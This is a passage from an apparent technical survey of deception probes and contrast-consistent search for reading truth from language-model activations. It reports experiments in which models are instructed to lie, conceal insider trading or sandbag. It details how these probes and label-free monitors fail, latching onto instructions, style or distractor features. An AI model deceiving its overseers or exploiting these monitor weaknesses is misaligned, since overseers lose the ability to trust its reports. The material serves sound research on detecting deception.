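In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its behavior matched the instruction about 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B followed the instruction on every trial. When a model always follows the instruction, the labels are clean, but a researcher can't use them to tell whether the probe detects lies or only instructions to lie.

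Gemma 3 sometimes answered correctly when instructed to lie, which makes it possible to test whether a probe detects false answers or the instruction to give them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar separated these correct answers from the lies and compared each group with honest examples. The probe on the 4B model had an AUROC of 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers. On the 27B model, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes evidently responded to the deceptive instruction, whether or not the model followed it. That might be useful for monitoring intent, but it does not identify false answers.

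Labels can also coincide without any instructions. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied two properties that usually agree, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it to be correct. Four models with 7B to 14B parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times per question. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and separately asked the model whether it believed each answer. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before this follow-up question.

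Correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed can be used to test whether a probe follows correctness or the model's opinion. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe to correctness labels in one subject and applied it to these conflicts in the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for endorsement and therefore only 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness. A probe can thus transfer between subjects and still follow the model's opinion of its answer. Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got wrong, so the results do not show how often such conflicts occur in normal use.

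### Frozen and refitted probes

Coinciding labels also make prompts hard to compare. To test whether a new prompt changes how a model represents truth, a researcher can refit the probe on honest examples collected under that prompt, or apply one frozen probe to every prompt. Jayabahu compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same weights throughout and 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on ally trials under one reference wording and applied it to the other 14.

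Refitting the probe for each of the 14 wordings gave AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe scored at least 0.875 on every wording. Their scores differed most under the strictest wording, which required the model to apply the rule on every rival request without exception. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that wording, so ordinary validation on honest examples could not have shown which to trust.

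Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain the spread. Jayabahu compared 12 pairs of wordings that produced nearly equal rates of deception. Within a pair, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, while the frozen AUROCs, available for ten pairs, differed by 0.025. Someone who reported only the refitted scores might conclude that small changes in wording make a model conceal the truth, even though much of the change was in the probe.

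A frozen probe can fail on new data even when a refitted probe succeeds. Jayabahu fitted a probe on both ally and rival trials with the bit stated in the prompt, then applied it to a version where the model has to infer the bit. The frozen probe scored as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model, while a probe refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether the old direction still works, while refitting tests whether a working direction can be learned from the new data. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before interpreting a difference as a change in the model.

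### Cues specific to the source dataset

Even when no other property matches the intended label exactly, many properties in a small dataset partly predict it. For the role-play probe in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples from Llama-3.1-8B after removing ambiguous replies. Each activation has 4,096 entries, far more than the number of examples, so some direction will separate almost any labelling of the data.

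The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the Insider Trading Report dataset, in which the model can disclose or conceal its use of inside information. Its AUROC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, in which the model has already concealed this and must answer a direct question about it, and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

To test whether the activations still contained the relevant information, the researchers computed the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. They described every activation by its position along the first 100 components and trained new probes on labelled examples from each target dataset. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. The 100 components therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but the role-play probe had combined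 them badly.

They then looked for a subset of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled target examples and refitted the probe on the role-play data. They stopped when no addition raised the score by more than 0.001. They kept between 8 and 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the probes trained directly on those datasets.

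Yoo and Skapars treat these scores as an upper bound because the search used target labels. They scored each probe on held-out target examples, which came from the same dataset as the examples that guided the search. A developer monitoring an unfamiliar kind of deception would have no labelled examples to guide a search. The result shows that suitable components exist, but not how to find them in advance. The bound is also rough because adding components one at a time can miss a better combination.

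Simpler rules for choosing components did not select the same ones. Choosing the components with the most variation worked as well as the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already worked fairly well. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave roughly the original performance, so the cues that probe used were largely the ones that failed to transfer.

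Even choosing components by the weights of a target-trained probe gave below-chance AUROC on Sandbagging, possibly because a component can separate honest from deceptive examples in both datasets but in opposite directions. Weights fitted on role-play would then move the score in the wrong direction.

The improvement reported in the previous section came from choosing components without target data. For each component, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, a technique also used to describe SAE features. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers instructed it to give low ratings to components that mainly reflected particular words or phrasing. No component received more than 6, and the researchers kept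 the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs.

| Components used by the role-play probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Selected with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Selection from descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging, so the ratings were informative but far from complete. One highly rated component contrasted denial and deflection with giving details, which could plausibly recur in many settings. The judge gave a 3 to a component that contrasted language about medical leave with language about project status, but the search with target labels had selected that component for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. A component's usefulness may not be obvious from its most extreme examples. The researchers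 also did not test whether the components cause the behaviour in their descriptions.

### Training text in a single style

Style is a source-specific cue that researchers can vary deliberately. Kumar trained probes on factual questions that Gemma 3 answered honestly or falsely, as instructed. The two instructions produced small differences in wording and tone, which a probe could use alongside any signal of deception. Kumar then added a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", to both the honest and the deceptive prompts.

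The original probes' AUROC, averaged across eight styles, was 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on the 4B, 0.609 on the 12B and 0.485 on the 27B. All four probes had scored at least 0.99 without the style instructions. Kumar suggests that the probes did worse on larger models because those models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes learned. The 1B model does not fit this trend, perhaps because it adopted the styles only partly.

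To test whether more varied training would help, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models. Kumar then tested the probes on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers, styles that were absent from training. The probes averaged 0.979 (4B) and 0.983 (27B), as reported in the previous section. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse was due entirely to narrow training data.

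At layer 34, training on varied styles raised the 27B probe's average on the four unseen styles by about 0.06, from 0.921 to 0.983. For the second experiment, Kumar had moved the probe to layer 34 from layer 27, where the average on the same styles was 0.485. Most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 was therefore present before any extra styles were added to training.

The change of layer is an obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. The ordinary probe's average on these four styles also rose between the experiments on the 4B model, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model.

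Varied training helped most with sarcasm, where it raised AUROC from 0.804 to 0.937 on the 4B model and from 0.793 to 0.932 on the 27B model. Childlike answers left almost no room for improvement. A probe that works in every style may still be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself, since that instruction accompanied every deceptive example in training and testing. Kumar considers this the more likely explanation because the original probes scored the same whether or not the model had lied. Separating deception from the instruction would require examples of deception that no system prompt had requested.

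### Information that the probes did not use

In the experiments on the secret bit, role-play and style, a linear probe could still recover the intended label from the target activations. The original probes failed because they had learned a different direction from their training examples. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether generated text is correct. These probes did worse on new datasets, especially those with longer outputs, although linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well. The paper attributes the drop to a change in how activations relate to correctness. If so, better training data can help only when a single direction predicts the label on both the old and new inputs.

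Researchers needed labels to establish any of this. Jayabahu's mixed probe used rival trials with known answers, which would not be available for a model that nobody had yet caught deceiving. A readable signal also need not influence what the model does. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the deceptive Gemma model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even with large additions.

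Lu's conflict cases are an exception to the general pattern. Lu tried to isolate correctness by taking the difference between correct and incorrect answers, once among answers the model endorsed and once among answers it rejected, and averaging the two. On conflicts from held-out questions in the same subject, the resulting direction ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than chance in only one of eight tests. The other seven AUROCs were between 0.219 and 0.483. A direction built the same way for the model's own judgement predicted that judgement with AUROCs between 0.649 and 0.915.

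Lu tested only difference-of-means probes, so another kind of probe might do better. But a model that rejects its own correct answer may not encode that the answer is correct, in which case no choice of training examples would help.

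## Contrast-consistent search: finding a direction without labels

A supervised probe can learn the wrong direction because several properties fit its source labels equally well. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces the labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

### Building and centring the pairs

Burns and colleagues build contrast pairs as described earlier, but the two answers can be words other than "Yes" and "No". For a film review, one version, x⁺, might end in "positive" and the other, x⁻, in "negative". The activations at their last tokens are φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

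To remove the effect of the appended word, they subtract each group's own average:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Subtracting μ⁺ removes whatever all the "positive" versions have in common, including the trace of the word itself. Burns and colleagues also rescale each group, but found that step less essential.

The subtraction works best when each answer is correct about half the time. Suppose truth adds a vector t to an activation and falsehood subtracts it, and let q be the fraction of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The average "Yes" activation then contains (2q − 1)t as well as the trace of the word. This term is zero at q = 0.5. At q = 0.9, subtracting the average leaves 0.2t on the true "Yes" statements and −1.8t on the false ones, and the variance along t falls to 36% of its balanced value. If every correct answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes the truth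 component along with the trace of the word.

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets by correct answer, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the training set is unbalanced, and questions whether the method is truly unsupervised. An electronics shop that trained on its customers' questions would have an unbalanced set if most of the correct answers were "No", and it might not know this without labels.

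### The loss

CCS converts each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, using the same function as logistic regression:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b).

It then adjusts θ and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

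| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, and the confidence term, which squares the smaller probability, is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe could reach a loss of zero by assigning 0.5 to everything if the loss had only the consistency term, or by assigning 0 to everything if it had only the confidence term. Burns and colleagues run the optimisation from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

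To answer a question, they average the two estimates of the probability that x⁺ is true:

½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)].

The pair (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this average exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. The answer depends only on which score is higher, so a pair scored (0.9, 0.7) yields "Yes" even though the probe rates both contradictory statements as probably true.

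CCS can therefore choose well between two answers without being able to judge a single statement. Its outputs are also poor probabilities. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, Fry and colleagues fitted CCS to two parts of the question-answering model UnifiedQA: the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which writes the answer. The outputs were more extreme for the encoder, but accuracy was only 52%, compared with 98% for the decoder.

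### Choosing the sign

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p. A perfect probe that scores each pair (1, 0) or (0, 1) still has a loss of zero after the reversal, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". With imperfect scores, the loss can change a little. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and its loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because the confidence term is smaller for low values, which has no connection with truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a symmetric confidence term that removes the difference.

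Published evaluations usually use labels to decide which sign of the direction means "true", so their scores depend on one bit of supervision. If a probe guesses at random, independently on each of 400 test questions, choosing the better sign raises its expected accuracy only from 50% to about 52%. The choice matters much more if the direction happens to be related to truth, because flipping the sign can then raise accuracy from 25% to 75%.

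Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gave untrained probes with random directions the same choice of sign as CCS. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so random-probe accuracy is a fairer baseline for CCS than 50%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If CCS places statements A and B in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. "A and B" must then be false and "A or B" must be true, so the group that either combined statement falls into shows which group is the true one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

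### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all now several generations old, on ten datasets on subjects such as sentiment, news topics and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes the answer the model assigns the higher probability. Because models are often biased towards one answer regardless of the question, they also calibrated the zero-shot method by shifting its threshold until each answer came up half the time.

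CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for plain zero-shot answers and 67.2% for calibrated ones. Supervised logistic regression, trained and tested on the same dataset, reached 83.7%. These averages omit T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

The four-point advantage of CCS over calibrated answers varied by model. CCS gained 12.7 points on T5 and 5.7 on GPT-J, but about two points on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and it did about two points worse on RoBERTa. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, about half that of the calibrated answers.

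In one experiment, the researchers put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. It is unclear whether the wrong answers misled the model, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The prefix may have hurt accuracy by being unlike the model's usual inputs.

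In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on one dataset and applied it to the others. A direction fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than fitting CCS separately on each dataset. This suggests that unrelated tasks share a direction related to correctness.

However, this was an easier test than the transfer tests of supervised probes described earlier. The researchers centred the activations separately for each dataset, so the method adapted to the target dataset's averages. Keeping the better sign on each test set would also make a direction that ranked the target answers backwards look like a success.

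### Simpler methods on the same pairs

A researcher can use the pairs to look for a direction without the CCS loss. Each pair gives a difference vector, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), in which much of what the two texts share cancels out. The simplest method takes the first principal component of these vectors and classifies each pair by the sign of its score. K-means instead divides the vectors into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearer of two averages and recalculating the averages. Burns and colleagues also tried searching for directions along which the differences form two tight groups.

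| Method | Burns and colleagues | Fry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random probe | not tested | 63.9% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | not tested |
| First principal component | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Two-group search | 69.8% | not tested |
| CCS | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 86.7% |

The columns cover different models and datasets. In the original experiments, the first principal component and the two-group search recovered about 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. These percentages overstate how close the two methods came to CCS, because a classifier whose sign can be flipped always reaches at least 50% accuracy. The principal component recovered about 91% of CCS's gain over 50%. Still, principal component analysis, a standard method with no explicit rule about negation, came close to CCS, and it did slightly better on average in Fry and colleagues' tests.

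The likely explanation is that the accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs. If the two texts in a pair differ mainly in which one is true, almost any method that looks for a strong pattern in their differences has a good chance of finding truth. Fry and colleagues draw the same conclusion after finding that several losses give similar accuracy.

The principal-component method also rewards consistency indirectly. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Then

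Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

The first two terms are large when the scores spread widely, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when one score tends to rise as the other falls, which resembles consistency. The method can go wrong when a direction has so much variance that the first two terms outweigh the last.

Schouten and Bloem observed failures of this kind in Llama-2-7b. When they read activations at the answer itself, the first principal component classified 99% of the city statements and 94% of the Amazon reviews correctly. At the full stop after the answer, its accuracy was only 51% and 53%, while CCS had median accuracies of 98% and 93%. The second principal component was 97% accurate on the cities and 92% on the reviews, so truth was now the second-strongest pattern. The pairs alone are therefore not always enough, and the choice of loss matters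 more at some tokens than at others.

### What the CCS loss adds

Fry and colleagues tried to identify what CCS optimises by building a simpler loss from two quantities. Let σ_d² be the average squared difference between the two scores in a pair, and σ_m² the average squared sum. For a direction of length 1, they minimise

(λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m².

At λ = 0, the loss rewards only large differences, much like the principal-component method. As λ rises, it increasingly rewards pairs whose scores cancel. The λ that best reproduced CCS's directions was always at least 0.9, which suggests that CCS gives most weight to cancellation. The directions found at those values of λ had an average cosine of 0.63 with CCS's directions, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS.

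When Fry and colleagues instead chose λ to maximise accuracy on labelled training examples, average test accuracy rose to 75.6%. This was higher than CCS, but the comparison is unfair because the labels were used to choose λ as well as the sign. No method was best on every model. For example, CCS averaged 83% and the principal component 75% on UnifiedQA's decoder, while CCS averaged 77% and the principal component 86% on DeBERTa.

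Schouten and Bloem removed the terms of the CCS loss one at a time. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both terms, 98% with the confidence term alone and 70% with the consistency term alone. Accuracy with consistency alone stayed low even when they used other methods, such as fixing the length of θ, to stop the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. This suggests that the confidence term does more than prevent that solution, which is the usual explanation for it.

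Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations barely vary. Both scores in a contrast pair are then near zero, so they cancel whether or not the direction is related to truth. The confidence term steers CCS towards directions with more variation, where cancellation is more informative. But it does so even when the property of interest accounts for little of the variation.

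They argue that the scores should cancel relative to how much they vary. One of their methods drops the two variance terms from the equation above and finds the direction that makes the covariance between s⁺ and s⁻ most negative. This direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, so it can be computed directly with standard linear algebra, without a random starting point. This method matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS was reliable, including the city statements and reviews at the full stop.

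Elsewhere, CCS depended heavily on its starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs. The eigenvector method has a single solution, which was 82% accurate. It also gives each direction an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the paired scores oppose each other. Where CCS was unreliable, the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the rest tended to be smaller. A researcher without labels could therefore take a small gap as a sign that the pairs differ in more than one way. But a large eigenvalue does not show that its direction represents truth.

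### Many directions with similar accuracy

Roger tested whether CCS identifies one special direction. After fitting CCS, he repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

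Twenty perpendicular directions need not represent 20 different properties. Suppose every true statement had the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three entries would classify the statements perfectly, although all three carry the same information. Removing the difference-of-means direction, (1, 1, 1), would make the true and false activations identical. Similarly, when Roger removed the difference of means between true and false statements from the real activations, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

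In a comment on the post, Burns agreed that CCS does not find a unique direction and said the paper had never claimed it did. He was more interested in whether the 20 directions sort statements into the same groups, which would make them equivalent for his purposes. They may well be equivalent on familiar datasets, since each is accurate, but they could disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and the CCS loss offers little basis for choosing among them.

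Roger also found that CCS often fits its training pairs much better than new ones. The loss on test pairs was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from assigning 0.4 to everything. Many of these probes scored both answers in a pair as true or both as false, but still usually gave the correct answer the higher score. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction has the logical properties that motivated the method.

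CCS also became much less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J when Roger added a confirmation such as "That's right!" after the answer, while logistic regression did not. CCS was more robust eight layers earlier. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so information about the preceding statement may be harder to find there.

### The case for searching without labels

Despite these problems, CCS can help when people cannot judge answers well enough to label them, because it needs only the questions and their two possible answers. A probe trained on human labels might learn what a human would say instead of what is true, and better labelling cannot fully remove this risk. CCS can also work with few examples. Burns and colleagues sometimes obtained good results from a single pair, though results varied greatly between datasets.

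Some evidence suggests that CCS can use information missing from a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues placed the answer in the middle of an Amazon review prompt and used a version of DeBERTa without the extra training that makes its outputs suitable for classification. Calibrated answers from the outputs were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%.

Burns and colleagues hoped that such methods could eventually expose deliberate lies. A model that learned to mislead opponents in the board game Diplomacy might still represent whether its statements were true. They did not test CCS on deception, but stress tests from 2026 examine some of the conditions it would need to work. For CCS to detect a lie, the model would have to know the answer and represent its truth while processing the text. CCS would also have to select that representation over any other property that gives the two answers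 opposite scores. Burns and colleagues expected few other properties to do this, but a prominent feature such as sentiment can also divide the pairs.

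## Why label-free search can find a prominent feature instead of truth

CCS relies on the assumption that few properties other than truth give the two halves of a contrast pair confident and opposite scores. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can do this. They also found that CCS, principal component analysis and k-means often sort questions by a salient feature (one that accounts for much of the variation in the activations), even when that feature is unrelated to truth.

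### Every yes-or-no property fits the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could assign 1 whenever the correct answer is "positive", or whenever the question has an even number of letters. Theorem 1 concerns a probe that scores the two halves of each contrast pair as

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The theorem states that this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that its final answers are exactly h. The proof substitutes these scores into the loss. The consistency term becomes

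[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.

The confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))². This is also 0, because h(q) is either 0 or 1. The probe's answer to the question is

½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q).

Suppose a researcher wants to classify four film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt happens to end in "Banana" or "Shed". Let h be 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed".

| Review | Last word | Correct answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
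|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising | Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Praising | Shed | positive | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| Critical | Banana | negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Critical | Shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |

The probe gets half the reviews right, yet its loss is zero. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of answers, and for each pattern there is a probe with zero loss. Only two of the 16 patterns follow the correct answers, and one of those two reverses every answer.

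The probe in the table has to give a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", so it responds to a combination of the inserted word and the appended answer. A probe that detected only "Banana" would not have a low loss, because it would give 1 to both halves of a "Banana" pair, scoring the review as both positive and negative.

### From perfect probes to real ones

The outputs of a real probe lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss never quite reaches zero. By Theorem 2, there is still no general guarantee that truth has a lower loss than its rivals. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a second probe that has the same loss and sorts the questions in the new way.

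To construct it, keep both scores wherever the first probe already gives the desired answer, and replace each p with 1 − p wherever it does not. The pair (0.9, 0.2), for example, becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". (Exact ties at 0.5 are an exception.)

The theorem requires a symmetrised loss, whose confidence term is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This removes the original loss's bias towards low scores, so the score pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues also use this version in their experiments.

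Neither theorem shows that CCS will find the wrong property. Both allow a probe to assign scores in any way, whereas a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of an activation's entries. A linear probe can still fit almost any pattern on a small training set, but the pattern will carry over to new questions only if the activations encode the property linearly.

Even if a linear probe can express the wrong classifier, training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues note that the outcome could depend on the prompt, the optimisation method and the model. But the theorems mean that a low loss is not evidence that the probe has found truth. If CCS succeeds, it must be because of how a particular model arranges its activations.

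### Why subtracting the averages does not prevent the failure

The inserted word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so it should cancel when CCS compares them. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) recalls doubting that some of the reported results were possible. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the model may encode the combination of two properties along a separate direction, in addition to the direction for each property.

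In an invented example, each activation has three entries. The first is 1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The third is the product of the first two.

| Answer and inserted word | Activation | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| positive, Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
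| negative, Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

If the two words are equally common, the average is (1, 0, 0) for the "positive" texts and (−1, 0, 0) for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages removes the first entry, as intended. The second entry is equal in both halves of a pair, so it cancels in their difference. But the third entry remains, so the difference is (0, 0, 2) for a "Banana" question and (0, 0, −2) for a "Shed" question. A probe that uses this entry sorts the questions by the inserted word and gives the two halves of every pair opposite scores.

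Truth has the same form. The answer "positive" is true of a praising review and false of a critical one, so the truth of the completed text depends on the combination of the appended answer and the review's sentiment. CCS works only if that combination remains after the subtraction. Removing every combination with the appended answer would remove truth too.

Marks tested whether models encode arbitrary combinations of properties, expecting that they do not. He took statements about cities and their negations, put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and read the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. One label was positive when the text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination, but a linear probe could read it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as it could for every other pair of properties he tried.

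Marks then subtracted separate averages from the negated and unnegated statements. A linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the combination of "not" with the speaker's name. The explanation of the "Banana" result depends on this behaviour, although Marks observed it in a different model. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, with Alice, Bob and Amazon reviews, reported a weaker preliminary result. Accuracy was at most 75% on the combination, compared with over 90% on each property alone.

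Marks also found that the combination was much less prominent than its parts. The presence of "not" and the speaker's name appeared along the first and third principal components, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth. An arbitrary combination is therefore not always more prominent than truth, and only experiments can show when it is.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues used three datasets from the original CCS paper: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ yes-or-no questions and DBpedia topic classification. Their main model was Chinchilla-70B. They also tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

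The first experiment added "Banana" to a random half of the IMDb prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, principal component analysis and k-means had all classified sentiment accurately on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompts. With the words added, their accuracy fell to chance, 50%.

An accuracy of 50% could mean that a method had found nothing, so the researchers also scored the methods on identifying the inserted words. The principal component and k-means did this with high accuracy. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point, fell into two groups, and many of them identified the words perfectly.

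The effect depended on how prominent the correct answer already was. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's first principal component still tracked the correct answer, and the inserted word appeared along the second. The first principal component and k-means therefore still classified topics well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant than the other models, although some of its CCS runs also learned the inserted word.

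### Alice's stated opinion

"Banana" has nothing to do with a film review, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review and Alice's opinion of it, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

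On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. The methods predicted her opinion after a single mention of it on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several repetitions on T5-FLAN-XXL. The results were similar at other layers of Chinchilla.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on smaller models and found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on sentiment, but only a few runs had learned Alice's opinion, and most had apparently learned neither property. On the other models, her opinion often did interfere with the probes, though less than on Chinchilla.

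### Alice's implied opinion

In the third experiment, the task is to choose between two topics for a short text. The prompt shows Alice answering three examples, but she never gives an opinion on the question the probe has to answer. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the correct topic is "company", and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word. Half of the test questions were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would score close to zero on the company questions.

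Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla followed Alice on company questions. These runs performed fairly well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The principal component and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of question. But Chinchilla's activations formed separate clusters for company and other questions when plotted along the first three principal components, so the distraction was present even though it did not affect the accuracy of those two methods.

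Results varied between models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the label-free methods were accurate with or without Alice's bias. On T5-11B, CCS was only about 60% accurate on the other topics under both prompts but did much better on companies. The researchers concluded that it had mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else, rather than truth from falsehood.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS run learned to follow Alice, and the first principal component classified every company question correctly. The model's own answers did follow her, and their accuracy on those questions fell from 96% to 39%. Here, a label-free method recovered the correct topic when the model's output did not give it.

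Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral. If so, the problem might grow as models get larger and represent other people's opinions more clearly. But Chinchilla and Mistral also differ in their training, and T5-FLAN-XXL and T5-11B gave different results even though they are the same size.

### Prompt wording

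In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions without inserting a distraction. They used three prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true. The "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

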